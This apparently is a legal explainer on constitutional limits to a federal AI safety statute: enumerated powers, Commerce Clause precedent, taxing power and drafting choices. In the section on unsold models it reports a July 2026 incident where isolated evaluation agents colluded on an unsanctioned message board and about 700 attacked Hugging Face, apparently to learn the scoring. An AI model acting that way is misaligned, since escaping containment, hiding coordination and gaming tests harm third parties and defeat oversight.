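# Constitutional limits on Congress's power to write AI safety laws

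## What an AI safety statute would do and where the Constitution constrains it

An AI safety statute is an act of Congress that places duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models, to prevent serious harm such as a large cyberattack or a model acting outside its developer's control. The United States Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and forbids some uses of them, and these limits apply even when the danger is real. Judges strike down statutes that exceed those powers or use them in a forbidden way.

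Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI safety statute by early December 2026, though there were many bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time): the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts.

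For now, federal policy relies on cooperation. Under an executive order of June 2026, the government asks companies for up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The administration has since reached an accord with the leading labs, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding, even though it now includes an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. The administration may be stricter in practice than these documents suggest, since Hashim and colleagues write that a licensing law would in effect formalize what it already does.

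### How Congress makes a law and how courts test it

A bill becomes a federal statute when the House of Representatives and the Senate pass the same text and the President signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. The process is deliberately slow. Eskridge and Rao explain in *Article I, Section 1* that the framers expected the Senate to soften or block hasty popular measures from the House.

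The statute also needs a source of authority. A state legislature may act on any subject that the Constitution does not put off limits, but Congress has only the powers that the Constitution assigns to it. These are called the enumerated powers, and most of them are in Article I, Section 8. California passed a frontier AI law in 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines its first year. The state's legislators did not have to find a clause in the Constitution that covers AI models, but Congress would have to find one to pass the same law. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), a health insurance case reprinted by Open Casebook, the Supreme Court reasoned that a list of powers makes sense only if Congress lacks the powers that are not on it.

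Congress has used the commerce power, which covers trade among the states and with foreign nations, to pass many criminal, civil rights and environmental laws. The Congressional Research Service's *The Powers of Congress* (2016) lists it among the powers Congress uses most, along with the powers to tax, to spend and to manage federal property. The commerce power is broad but limited. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on having a gun near a school because possessing a gun there is not an economic activity that substantially affects interstate commerce.

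Section 8 ends with the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws that help carry out its listed powers. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Court upheld the Bank of the United States on this basis, even though the Constitution does not mention a national bank and the framers had rejected a power to create one. Chief Justice John Marshall's test, which Justia's *Necessary and Proper Clause* reproduces, accepts any means "plainly adapted" to a legitimate end, provided the Constitution does not prohibit it. If Congress may regulate the sale of AI models, it may probably also require the records and inspections that make the regulation work. But the clause cannot support a statute if no listed power covers the underlying activity.

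A statute can be unconstitutional even when it falls within one of Congress's powers. The Congressional Research Service calls the boundaries of those powers "internal" limits and identifies three "external" limits: the independence of the states, the separation of powers among the federal branches, and individual rights. For example, a ban on distributing political pamphlets across state lines would fall within Congress's power over interstate commerce but violate the First Amendment. A court would check an AI statute against both kinds of limits.

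Congress rarely writes technical detail. It passes a statute that sets duties and names an agency, and the agency writes regulations, also called rules, which bind companies as fully as the statute does. If a statute required developers to test every covered model (one that meets the statute's definition) for dangerous hacking ability, the regulation would specify which tests count, how often to run them and what score would require the developer to withhold the model. Perhaps the most important reason for this division of labor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, is that agencies have technical expertise that members of Congress lack.

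Agencies can change rules faster than Congress can change statutes, but the process still takes months. Under the default procedure, the agency publishes a proposal, typically takes public comments for at least 30 days, responds to them, publishes the final rule and then waits at least 30 more days before the rule takes effect. The two waiting periods typically total at least two months, and drafting, reading comments and White House review of significant rules add more time. An agency may skip the comment stage when taking comments would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest, and Congress may write a different procedure into the statute.

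Courts check both layers through judicial review, the power of judges to refuse to apply an unconstitutional law. The Constitution's text does not mention this power. The Supreme Court first used it against an act of Congress in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), and the Federal Judicial Center's *Marbury v. Madison* (2020) traces the reasoning. President John Adams had appointed William Marbury a justice of the peace, but Marbury never received the document that made the appointment official. Relying on a 1789 statute, he went straight to the Supreme Court for an order to deliver it. Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that Marbury had a right to the document. But he held that the Constitution lists the kinds of case a person may begin in the Supreme Court, that Marbury's was not one of them, and that Congress could not add to the list. He reasoned that a judge must follow the Constitution when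 a statute conflicts with it.

Courts review a statute only when someone with a concrete injury sues, and a developer facing an expensive new duty would have little trouble showing one. The developer could bring a facial challenge, which attacks the law in general, or object only to how the law applies to its own case. If the court strikes down one part of the statute, it then decides whether the rest survives, a question called severability. A developer challenging a regulation could also argue that the agency acted arbitrarily, went beyond the statute or skipped a required procedure.

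### What "optimal" means when a lawsuit is likely

The optimal AI safety statute is the one that would reduce risk the most among those likely to survive Supreme Court review. It would differ from the statute a legislature would write if it cared only about reducing risk. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) advises lawmakers to choose policies that courts will uphold and that carry a low risk of litigation. The first part of this advice is sounder than the second, because companies with a great deal of money at stake will probably sue over any rule that costs them much. A drafter who tries to avoid lawsuits altogether will end up with a statute that does very little.

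Drafters can roughly compare bills by multiplying the risk reduction each would bring by its chance of surviving a constitutional challenge. In a hypothetical example, a sweeping statute that would cut risk by 10 units and has a 40 percent chance of surviving scores 4, while a narrower one that would cut risk by 7 units and has a 90 percent chance scores 6.3. Severability changes this calculation, because a drafter can risk including a legally doubtful provision if the others work without it. A legally weak definition of "covered model" is far more dangerous than a legally weak audit clause, since every duty in the statute depends on the definition.

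This meaning of "optimal" leaves out much of what legislators weigh, including economic growth and competition with China. Americans disagree about what the goal should be. Rubenstein, in *Federalism & Algorithms*, argues that a national AI policy needs a shared commitment on what to optimize for and that the country is "nowhere close" to one. Treating risk reduction as the goal does not settle that dispute, but it makes it possible to see how much each constitutional limit reduces safety.

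### The provisions a statute might contain

In September 2026, twenty organizations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by the government, evaluation of models before companies deploy them internally or externally, and mandatory independent audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the signatories, published the letter (ARI, 2026), which cites that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers. Other proposals go further and include limits on how fast a developer's models may gain capabilities.

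| Provision | Why safety advocates want it | The constitutional question |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and reporting | Officials cannot respond to a dangerous model or an accident that they have never heard about. | May Congress demand information about a model that its developer has not sold, and does the demand compel speech? |
| Mandatory testing | Tests can reveal dangerous abilities while the developer can still hold the model back. | How much may Congress leave to an agency in deciding what to test for and what counts as failure? |
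| Approval requirement | A regulator can stop a harmful release beforehand, whereas a fine comes after the damage. | Is releasing a model a form of speech, so that a license to release it restrains speech in advance? |
| Limits on training or capability growth | Automated AI research could move faster than testing and human oversight can follow. | Does any listed power cover work inside a laboratory, and has Congress clearly authorized so large a step? |
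| Outside audits | Companies should not be the only judges of their own safety claims. | May a private auditor hold the power to decide whether another company has obeyed the law? |
| Evaluators inside companies | Developers use new models internally before the public sees them, and evaluators on site can test them at that stage. | Is a permanent government presence on private premises an unreasonable search, and does it endanger trade secrets? |
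| Penalties | A company can ignore a duty that costs nothing to break. | May the agency impose fines itself, or must it prove its case to a jury in court? |
| Preemption (displacing state law) | A federal minimum protects people in states that have no AI law, provided that stricter state laws stay in force. | May Congress block state laws without putting any federal rule for companies in their place? |

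The approval requirement has the most familiar counterparts in existing law. Mark and Scher compare it to federal certification of aircraft designs, staged review of new drugs, and licensing of nuclear reactors, first for construction and then for operation. In each case the company must show that its product is safe before proceeding. Courts have accepted these systems for decades, which helps the case for an AI version. But the comparison is incomplete because AI systems, unlike aircraft and reactors, are software and produce text, and those features raise First Amendment issues.

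Advocates and developers disagree most about preemption. Developers want one set of national rules, while many safety groups fear that a weak federal law would displace stronger state laws. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, contained a three-year preemption clause aimed at state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but still judged it "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption. The stakes are high because states are free to act in the meantime, since, as Rubenstein points out, the absence of federal law cannot displace state law.

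The choice between private and government assessors may look purely practical, but it also changes the legal risk. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which private assessors would evaluate models, and notes that with roughly five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Government assessment would also avoid the question of whether a private body may hold public power. However, it would depend on CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, because a testing requirement binds only to the extent that the center has the staff and tools to keep up with new releases.

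### Why each wish meets a different doctrine

Safety advocates want rules that are broad, can be updated quickly by officials, apply before any sale, and are enforced by a regulator insulated from politics. Each feature has a sensible reason behind it, but each is limited by a different line of Supreme Court cases.

Broad statutory language appeals to advocates because nobody can list in advance every dangerous thing a future model might do. But under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for action of vast economic or political significance. If a statute told the Commerce Department to "ensure that AI is safe," a judge might well doubt that those words allow the department to halt the training of a frontier model.

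Quick updating means that an agency, rather than Congress, sets the standards from year to year. The nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to delegate legislative power, so the statute must give the agency an intelligible principle, meaning enough guidance to steer its choices. The slowness of agency rulemaking is a separate obstacle. Mark and Scher see it as a larger problem for approval rules than a First Amendment challenge, which they expect the rules to survive.

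Rules that apply before any sale would cover models that a company builds and uses only internally. Advocates care about this stage because a model can escape human control even if it is never sold. But because nobody has bought or sold anything yet, such rules raise the *Lopez* problem that the regulated activity may not count as commerce. A rule that also requires permission to publish the model may be a prior restraint, which is a government order or licensing rule that blocks speech before it takes place.

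A regulator insulated from political pressure could refuse to allow a politically convenient AI release. Congress usually provides this insulation through removal protection, a rule that the President may dismiss an official only for stated causes. Removal protection conflicts with the President's control over the executive branch, the issue in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

The remedies also conflict with each other. Congress can answer the worries about delegation and clear authorization by writing detailed standards into the statute, but then only another act of Congress can change them. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, made this objection in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, saying that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work." He would rely on competing independent verifiers instead, which again raises the question about private power. Detailed standards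 do, however, leave a President who controls the regulator less room to weaken them, so they can recover some of the protection that an insulated agency would have given.

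## The commerce power and models that are never sold

The Constitution lets Congress "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations, and among the several States," and most of an AI safety statute would rest on that power. It fits a product on sale across the country very well, but less so a model before release, when the developer may already be using it though nobody has bought it. Safety advocates especially want the law to cover that period.

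### What counts as interstate commerce

In *Lopez*, the case about guns near schools, the Supreme Court identified three categories of things Congress may regulate under the commerce power. The first is the channels of interstate commerce, meaning routes such as highways, telephone networks and the internet. The second is the instrumentalities of commerce, such as trucks and aircraft, along with the people and goods moving between states. The Court said Congress may regulate and protect these "even though the threat may come only from intrastate activities." The third is activities that substantially affect interstate commerce, even when they take place entirely within one state.

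Most of the hard cases concern substantial effects. The modern law begins with *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). Congress had limited how much wheat each farmer could grow, to keep the price up. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, harvested 239 bushels more than his limit and argued that Congress could not regulate wheat for use on his own farm. The Court disagreed, because a farmer who grows his own wheat does not need to buy it. One farmer's effect on the national price is trivial, but the combined effect of all farmers in the same position is large. Lawyers call this adding up of small effects aggregation.

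For half a century after *Wickard*, until *Lopez*, the Court upheld every regulation of private conduct that Congress based on the commerce power. In *Lopez*, the government argued that guns in schools lead to violent crime, which raises insurance costs, and that frightened students learn less and become less productive workers. The majority answered that this reasoning would let Congress regulate almost anything, including family law and what schools teach. It also pointed out that the statute had no jurisdictional element, a clause requiring the government to prove a stated link to interstate commerce in each case.

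*United States v. Morrison* (2000) made the distinction between economic and noneconomic activity more important. Congress had given victims of gender-motivated violence a right to sue their attackers in federal court. The Court struck down that right because such violence, however much it costs the economy, is not economic activity. The Court had previously upheld laws based on an activity's aggregate effect on commerce only when the activity was economic, and the majority declined to extend that reasoning to violent crime.

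*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) showed that the commerce power remained substantial after these two rulings. Two Californians used marijuana for medical reasons, as state law allowed, and one of them grew six plants at home. The Court held that Congress could ban this. It defined economic activity broadly, as the production, distribution and consumption of commodities, and reasoned that homegrown marijuana could enter the illegal interstate market and undercut the federal ban. Congress needed only a rational basis for thinking so, and did not have to prove that these two patients had any effect.

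The most recent limit comes from *NFIB v. Sebelius*, the 2012 health insurance case. Congress had required most Americans to have health insurance, partly because uninsured people shift the cost of their care to others. Chief Justice Roberts and the four dissenting justices agreed that the commerce power did not support this, because it lets Congress regulate commerce that exists but does not let it force people into commerce. (The requirement survived as a tax.)

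These cases are not entirely consistent. A court would probably ask whether the regulated activity is economic, whether Congress could rationally conclude that all such activity together substantially affects interstate commerce, and whether the people the law regulates are already engaged in some activity.

### Models that companies sell, and models they keep

A commercial model sold nationwide is the easy case. Customers in every state send it requests over the internet and pay for the answers, so its output moves through a channel of commerce and the sales are economic activity. Congress can also regulate what happens before the sale. In *United States v. Darby* (1941), the Court upheld federal wage and hour rules for workers who made goods for shipment to other states. By the same reasoning, Congress may regulate how an AI company trains and tests a model that it plans to sell nationwide.

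A company that trains a model in a single data center and allows only its own staff to use it would argue that there has been no transaction, and that the statute's aim is public safety, which is ordinarily the states' job. This objection has some force, but training a frontier model is a very large business undertaking, and if the model writes code for the company's products or does the research behind them, its use is part of producing something for sale. *Wickard* also supports federal regulation, since a company that builds its own coding model has less reason to buy one from a competitor.

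The reasoning in *Raich* is probably even more useful to Congress. If the statute regulated models only from the date of sale, a developer could postpone its duties by postponing the sale, while using the model as much as it liked. A court could accept that this gap would make the rules for released models work badly. The argument depends on a real federal scheme for the commercial market, so it would not support a law that regulated only internal models.

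*Morrison* is the main danger to the statute. The high cost of violent crime did not save the law in that case, and a defense based mainly on the cost of a catastrophe could fail for the same reason. The government would do better to argue first that training and using the model are economic activities, and only then turn to the harm. Existing precedent favors Congress on that argument, though the Supreme Court has never considered anything quite like an internal AI model.

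An incident in July 2026 gives Congress a more direct argument. AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

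These agents were taking a test rather than serving customers, but they attacked a business with users across the country and the world. That makes relevant the part of *Lopez* that lets Congress protect the instrumentalities of commerce from threats that start within one state. The causal chain is also shorter than in *Lopez*, where the government needed several steps to connect a gun in a school to the national economy. Here the agents went directly from an evaluation to another company's computers.

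The July incident is good evidence for testing and containment duties on models that have strong hacking skills and run on networked machines. It is much weaker evidence for duties on models that lack those skills and don't run on networked machines. If a developer argued that it keeps its own models isolated, the incident would give a judge reason to doubt that isolation always works.

### Registration and the Corporate Transparency Act

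A registration duty raises a separate problem, because it might apply to a developer merely for having a model. The closest recent parallel is the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which requires companies to tell the Treasury Department who owns or controls them. Congress wanted to stop criminals from laundering money through anonymous shell companies. *Petition for Writ of Certiorari Before Judgment*, by Grossman, Shapiro and colleagues, who represented a group of challengers, quotes Treasury estimates that the original rules would have covered about 32.6 million existing companies and cost $22.7 billion in the first year.

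A federal district court in Alabama held the Act unconstitutional in 2024. The government's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, McArthur and colleagues, 2026) recounts the court's reasoning that the Act addressed the "isolated" act of filing incorporation papers, which is not economic or commercial activity. The court also thought the Act played no meaningful role in the government's larger efforts to regulate commerce and protect national security. Like the gun law in *Lopez*, the Act had no jurisdictional element.

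The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, reversed on December 16, 2025. It read the Act as a ban on anonymous business dealings. The judges said the Act regulates what a company must report after it incorporates, not incorporation itself, and that the companies it covers are "commercial by their very nature." *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act* (Hardy, Granwell and Danch, 2025) notes that the Act's exemption for inactive businesses helped the government answer the charge that the Act regulated inactivity.

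The court then found it rational to think that anonymous ownership, in the aggregate, substantially affects interstate commerce. It relied on findings by Congress that more than two million companies form each year, mostly in states that do not ask who owns them, and that this leaves investigators short of information. It did not mind the missing jurisdictional element, since neither it nor the Supreme Court had ever required one for an economic regulation. The challengers had also imagined companies that do business in only one state. The judges replied that a few edge cases cannot defeat a whole statute in a facial challenge. (They rejected a Fourth Amendment claim as well.)

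Two groups of challengers petitioned the Supreme Court. The National Small Business Association, which had lost in the Eleventh Circuit, called the ruling "a profound threat to federalism and individual liberty" (Leddy, *Group Urges Supreme Court to Hear Corporate Transparency Act Case*). In the other petition, from a Texas case in which a district court had blocked the Act, Grossman and colleagues argued that the Act regulates no activity, because owning a company is no more an activity than owning a wallet. They compared the Act to the insurance requirement in *NFIB* and said that if mere existence is enough to justify regulation, the commerce power has no limit.

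Their best example was one of their own clients, the Libertarian Party of Mississippi, which supports local candidates within one state and has few assets but still had to report. Thomson Reuters' *Corporate Transparency Act Challenges Still Pending as SCOTUS Term Wraps Up* quotes a related objection from a group of states, who wrote that companies are created by state law and that the ruling had for the first time put every state-chartered entity within Congress's reach.

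The government did little to defend the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning. The Treasury had issued a final rule in August 2026 that exempted all domestic companies, so the government's lawyers, Sauer and colleagues, argued that the dispute over those companies no longer mattered. They conceded that Congress cannot regulate inactivity under its power over interstate commerce. They relied instead on its power over foreign commerce, which the Court has called broader, and on the economic step a foreign company takes when it registers to do business in the United States.

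The Supreme Court denied both petitions on October 5, 2026, as reported in MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026). The Court left the Eleventh Circuit's decision in place without ruling on the merits. That decision binds courts in only three states, and California, home to most of the leading American AI labs, is not one of them.

An AI registration duty should be easier to defend than the Corporate Transparency Act. A company that trains a frontier model has hired engineers, bought or rented computing power and run it for weeks, which is hard to describe as merely existing. The risk is careless wording, such as a duty on "any person who possesses a covered model," which would invite the wallet comparison. Applying the duty to "any company that trains a covered model or uses one in its business" would avoid that comparison.

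The same distinction explains why *NFIB* does not bar Congress from requiring AI developers to buy audits and insurance. The people in *NFIB* were outside the insurance market and had done nothing to enter it. A developer that must pay for an audit is already in the AI business, just as a carmaker that must buy and install seat belts is already in the car business.

### Universities, hobbyists and home distillers

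Being a nonprofit does not exempt a university from the commerce power. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), a case about a nonprofit summer camp in Maine, the Court saw no reason to exclude a nonprofit's dealings from commerce. A university that trains a large model is likely to buy equipment from other states, take money from corporate sponsors and share the model with collaborators elsewhere. Its link to interstate commerce is stronger still if companies build products on its research.

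The link to interstate commerce is weakest for a small model that a graduate student trains on campus machines and nobody else uses. Congress might still argue that such models, taken together, affect the AI market. But the Court said in *Lopez* that education is traditionally a matter for the states, and a judge might see a federal rule for classroom projects as the kind of overreach the Court meant to stop in that case. A compute threshold, which triggers the statute's duties only above a set number of training operations, would avoid most of this problem by excluding small academic models.

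If a hobbyist trains a model at home and gives the weights away, Congress might regulate either the training or the release. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it. Posting them online sends them through a channel of interstate commerce, and it does not matter much that they are free. In *Caminetti v. United States* (1917), the Court upheld convictions for taking women across a state line for "immoral" purposes even though the men had no commercial motive. In *Raich*, one of the patients received her marijuana free from the people who grew it. Free weights can also replace paid models, much as Filburn's wheat replaced wheat from the market.

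Regulating the training itself, before the hobbyist has shared anything, is harder. The nearest current dispute is over a federal law that has banned distilling spirits at home for nearly 160 years, even for the distiller's own use. The penalty is up to five years in prison. In July 2024 a federal district court in Texas held that neither the taxing power nor the commerce power supports the ban. The government had argued that home distilling for personal consumption, in the aggregate, substantially affects interstate commerce. That argument closely resembles the one the Supreme Court accepted in *Wickard* and *Raich*. A writer for Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, thought the appeal could produce one of the most consequential modern rulings on the commerce power.

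When the Fifth Circuit ruled against the federal ban on home distilling in *McNutt* in April 2026, it did not decide the commerce question because, as a footnote explained, the government had forfeited the argument. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), the government's appeal to the Supreme Court, includes the full opinion. Eleven days after the Fifth Circuit's ruling, the Sixth Circuit upheld the same ban in a case brought by John Ream, who wants to make whiskey at home. It relied on the taxing power alone.

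The two appeals courts disagreed about how far Congress may go to prevent a harm. The Fifth Circuit thought that if Congress could ban home stills because they make tax evasion easy to hide, it could criminalize nearly anything people do at home. The Sixth Circuit thought the history justified the ban. Congress had tried for years to collect the tax, and a House committee had estimated that at least seven-eighths of all spirits went untaxed. AI regulation is also preventive, and a record of incidents and failed voluntary measures would probably help to defend it before judges who think like the Sixth Circuit.

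Ream's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Raich* or at least clarify it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported him in *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (Berry and Cavedon, 2026). The government urged the justices not to take up that question, saying in *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) that it no longer relies on the commerce power in either case and that no appeals court had ruled on it.

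On October 19 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the ban is constitutional, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court to decide legality of federal ban on distilling liquor* (2026). *McNutt* was still pending as of the Court's *Order List* (2026) of November 9. The government's petition in that case raises only the taxing power, so a decision probably won't change *Raich*.

*Raich* therefore remains the law, and it would probably allow Congress to regulate a hobbyist's training run as part of a wider regulatory scheme. But in the distilling cases, the only court to reach the commerce question ruled against Congress, and the Justice Department then chose not to contest that ruling. A future administration that disliked an AI statute could abandon the statute's best defense in the same way. Hobbyists rarely have the computing power to train a frontier model, so Congress would give up little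 safety by exempting home training and regulating the release of dangerous weights instead.

### Drafting that makes the link to commerce clear

Congress could most easily protect an AI statute from a Commerce Clause challenge by including a jurisdictional element, which requires the government to prove a link to interstate or foreign commerce in each case. After *Lopez*, Congress limited the school gun ban to guns that had moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affected it, and the federal appeals courts have upheld the new version. An AI statute could apply to anyone who "trains or uses a covered model in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce." Proving that link would rarely be difficult. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so nearly every large training run uses equipment that has crossed a border.

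The reach of an AI safety law depends partly on its exact wording. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), the Court held that a federal arson law covering buildings "used in" interstate commerce did not reach an ordinary private home. The homeowner had a mortgage and an insurance policy from other states, but the Court did not consider that a use of the house in commerce. The phrase "affecting commerce" is broader and signals that Congress means to use its full power. A law that covered only models "used in commerce" might accidentally leave out a model that a company keeps to itself.

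Some judges may not accept a jurisdictional element that everyone satisfies, though. When the Court declined to hear *Alderman v. United States* in 2011, Justice Thomas objected that Congress could not gain permanent power over body armor just because it had once been sold across a state line. He could raise the same objection about a computer chip. For internal models, the statute should therefore also name a closer connection, such as using the model to develop products for sale in other states or connecting it to the internet.

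Congress should also write findings, which are statements in the law about the facts that led Congress to pass it. Findings help a judge see an effect on commerce that is not obvious. They are not strictly necessary, since the Court upheld the marijuana ban in *Raich* without detailed findings about homegrown medical marijuana. They also may not be enough. In *Morrison*, the Court held that the commerce power did not support the law at issue, even though Congress had held years of hearings and found that gender-motivated violence kept victims from traveling and working, raised medical costs and lowered national productivity.

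The Court did not dispute those facts. It objected that Congress had traced every remote economic consequence of a violent crime, a method that would let Congress regulate murder or any other crime with a large total cost. More findings of the same kind would not have helped, because the law would still have regulated violence, not economic activity. Grossman and colleagues make a similar point about *NFIB*, where the commerce argument failed even though Congress had written extensive findings for the insurance requirement.

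Findings in an AI statute should therefore be narrow and concrete. They could describe the national market for AI models, explain how companies use unreleased models to build products for it, and cite the Hugging Face break-in as an attack on an online business during a test. They could also explain why rules for released models would fail if companies faced no rules before release. A long passage about the economic cost of human extinction would add very little, because almost any danger has an economic cost.

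The most important choice is what triggers the duty. Congress has long required businesses to report on activities that it may regulate, and in *Electric Bond & Share Co. v. SEC* (1938) the Supreme Court upheld such a requirement for holding companies that controlled gas and electric utilities. An AI statute should likewise impose reporting, testing and security duties when a company starts a large training run or uses a model in its business. Each section should state its own link to commerce, because the Texas judge in the distilling case emphasized that the provisions surrounding the ban on home distilling mentioned protecting tax revenue while the ban itself did not.

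The rules for models with no commercial use belong in a separate section. If a court ruled that Congress had exceeded its commerce power by regulating university experiments or home projects, it could strike down that section and leave the duties on companies in force.

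## Taxes, grants, defense and treaties as other sources of power

If a court decided that part of an AI safety statute went beyond the commerce power, the government could try to defend that part under Congress's powers to tax, attach conditions to federal money, provide for the national defense, regulate foreign trade or carry out treaties. It would most likely need to do so for models with no commercial use, such as university experiments. Each of these powers would support some useful provisions, but none is as good a basis for the whole statute as the commerce power.

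### A charge on large training runs

Congress may tax activities that it has no power to regulate directly, and it has done so when it doubted its other powers. *Power to Tax* (Halbrook 2025) describes the 1934 House hearings on a bill covering weapons such as silencers and short-barreled rifles. The bill's backers relied on the taxing power and conceded that Congress could not ban these weapons outright. The Supreme Court upheld the resulting National Firearms Act in *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937), a case about the Act's $200 annual tax on gun dealers. The Court reasoned that every tax regulates to some extent, and it declined to look for a hidden motive behind a law that raised revenue.

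Some charges, however, are so punitive that a court will call them penalties, which the taxing power alone does not support. Cushman's *NFIB v. Sebelius and the Transformation of the Taxing Power* traces this distinction to *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922). The American Bar Association recounts how Congress first tried to regulate goods made with child labor, lost in court, and then put a 10 percent tax on the profits of manufacturers that employed children. Chief Justice Taft held that this tax was really a penalty. An employer owed a tenth of its yearly profits whether it had employed one child for a day or hundreds for a year.

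The Supreme Court began narrowing the commerce power in 1995 but did not reconsider the scope of the taxing power until *NFIB*, the health insurance case (Cooter and Siegel 2012, *Not the Power to Destroy*). There the Court upheld the payment that uninsured people owed, even though Congress had called it a penalty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NFIB v. Sebelius*, the Court looked at how the payment worked and gave little weight to its obvious aim of changing people's behavior.

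Suppose Congress charged developers $200,000 for every 10^24 training operations beyond the first 10^25, and cut the bill by 75 percent if the developer completed a listed set of safety tests before anyone used the model. A run of 5 × 10^25 operations exceeds the exempt amount by 40 blocks of 10^24, so its developer would owe $8 million without the tests and $2 million with them. If the tests cost $3 million, running them would save the developer $3 million overall.

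| Feature | Child labor tax (struck down) | Health insurance payment (upheld) | Hypothetical training charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A tenth of a year's profits, however small the violation | Never more than the price of insurance | Rises with the size of the run |
| Does it depend on what the payer knew? | Yes | No | No |
| Who enforces it? | Tax officials and the Labor Department | The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | The IRS |
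| May a person pay and carry on? | In theory, but at a ruinous price | Yes | Yes |

A court would probably accept this charge as a tax. If the computing for the run cost $100 million, an extra $8 million would discourage untested training without making it impossible. A court would probably not accept a flat $5 billion charge as a tax if Congress imposed it on anyone who "knowingly" trained an untested model and told the AI regulator to collect it. That charge could still be a valid fine if the commerce power covered the training, but the taxing power would not authorize it.

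The Constitution also limits what Congress can tax and how. Congress must divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and the Court has treated taxes on personal property as direct. A tax on owning AI chips might fall under that rule, which would be nearly impossible to meet because a few states hold most of the chips. A tax on training a model should avoid the problem because it taxes an activity. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, which rules out a tax on sending model weights abroad. Revenue bills must start in the House.

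The main weakness of a tax is that a developer can lawfully pay the $8 million and train its untested model anyway. The companies that most worry safety advocates may be the most willing to pay. If Congress raised the rate until nobody would pay it, the charge would start to look like a penalty. The taxing power is therefore a poor basis for an approval requirement or a limit on capability growth.

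### Registration and other rules that support a tax

The records required for a compute tax may do more for safety than the revenue. To collect the tax, the IRS would need to know who trained a model, where, and with how much computing power, and Congress may require people to supply those facts. Distillers, for instance, must register their stills, obtain permits, give revenue officers keys to the premises and let them in by day or night, as Sauer and colleagues explain in the government's appeal in *McNutt*, the home distilling case. Congress could similarly require data centers to register and to keep logs of large training runs.

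Safety tests are harder to justify this way. A tax official needs to know how large a run was but has no obvious need to know whether the model can write malware. The discount partly solves this, because the IRS could demand test results from any developer that claimed it. Developers that did not claim it could still skip the tests.

The leading modern case on supporting rules of this kind is *United States v. Comstock* (2010). A federal law let the government keep sexually dangerous prisoners in custody after their sentences ended. The Constitution doesn't list a power to do this, but the Court upheld the law under the Necessary and Proper Clause. It reasoned that because Congress may create crimes to enforce its listed powers, it may also run prisons for the people convicted and, in turn, protect the public from the prisoners it holds. The Court also emphasized that the law was narrow,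 respected the states' interests and built on a long history of federal care for mentally ill prisoners.

*Comstock* would help justify the less obvious parts of an AI statute. If Congress can require developers to submit models for testing, it can probably also set security rules for the government's copies of the weights and punish anyone who steals them. But the reasoning must start from a valid exercise of a listed power, and judges disagree about how closely each further step must be connected to the one before it.

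In *McNutt*, the Fifth Circuit asked whether the ban on home distilling was "plainly adapted" to collecting the liquor tax, declining to read *Comstock* as requiring only a rational connection between a rule and a listed power. It concluded that the ban worked against collection because it stopped people from making spirits that the government could have taxed. The judges relied on *United States v. Dewitt* (1869), in which Congress had banned one kind of lamp oil and defended the ban as a way to raise more from its tax on other oils.

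Sauer and colleagues replied that the same objection would defeat any condition on a taxed activity, because even a registration rule loses some revenue when some people quit rather than register. They also pointed out that the banned oil in *Dewitt* was untaxed, whereas the distilling ban steers a taxed activity toward places where inspectors can find it. The Supreme Court agreed to settle the split with the Sixth Circuit, and the case was still pending at the start of December, according to *Home Liquor Tax Case Bubbles Up at U.S. Supreme Court* (Brown, 2026).

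The government has the stronger argument on registration, and even the Fifth Circuit accepted licensing because it allows production. A ruling for the home distillers would therefore probably not affect a registry of training runs. It would pose a greater risk to a ban on large runs outside approved data centers if the government could defend the ban only as a way to help collect a tax.

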